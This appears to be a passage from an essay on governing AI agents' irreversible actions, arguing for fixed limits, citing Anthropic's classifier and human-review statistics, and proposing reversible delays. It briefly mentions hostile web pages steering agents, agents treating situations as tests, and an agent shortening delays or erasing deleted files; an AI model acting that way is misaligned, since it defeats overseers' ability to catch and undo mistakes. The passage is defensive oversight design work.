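Irreversible actions are better governed by a fixed limit than by accumulated evidence, because a record long enough to justify them would take tens of thousands of runs, and the next model update would void it. Such a limit needs no record, and it applies equally when the model is new, when a web page is hostile, and when the agent treats its situation as a test. Anthropic keeps a category of actions that its classifier is meant never to approve, including sending code or secrets to outsiders. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

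Fixed limits need not slow the agent much. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible. A company could require a person to decide on that 0.8% and let the agent earn permission for the rest, one kind of task at a time. Even when the testers were fresh, they caught only 17% of dangerous commands, so sending people fewer requests won't be enough to make them careful. The requests should also look more like the plans that users do reject, with the consequences spelled out.

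Actions can also move from one group to the other. If a company holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, or keeps deleted files for a month, it can undo the agent's mistakes. The agent can then build a track record on those actions at an acceptable risk, as long as it isn't permitted to shorten the delay or permanently erase the deleted files.
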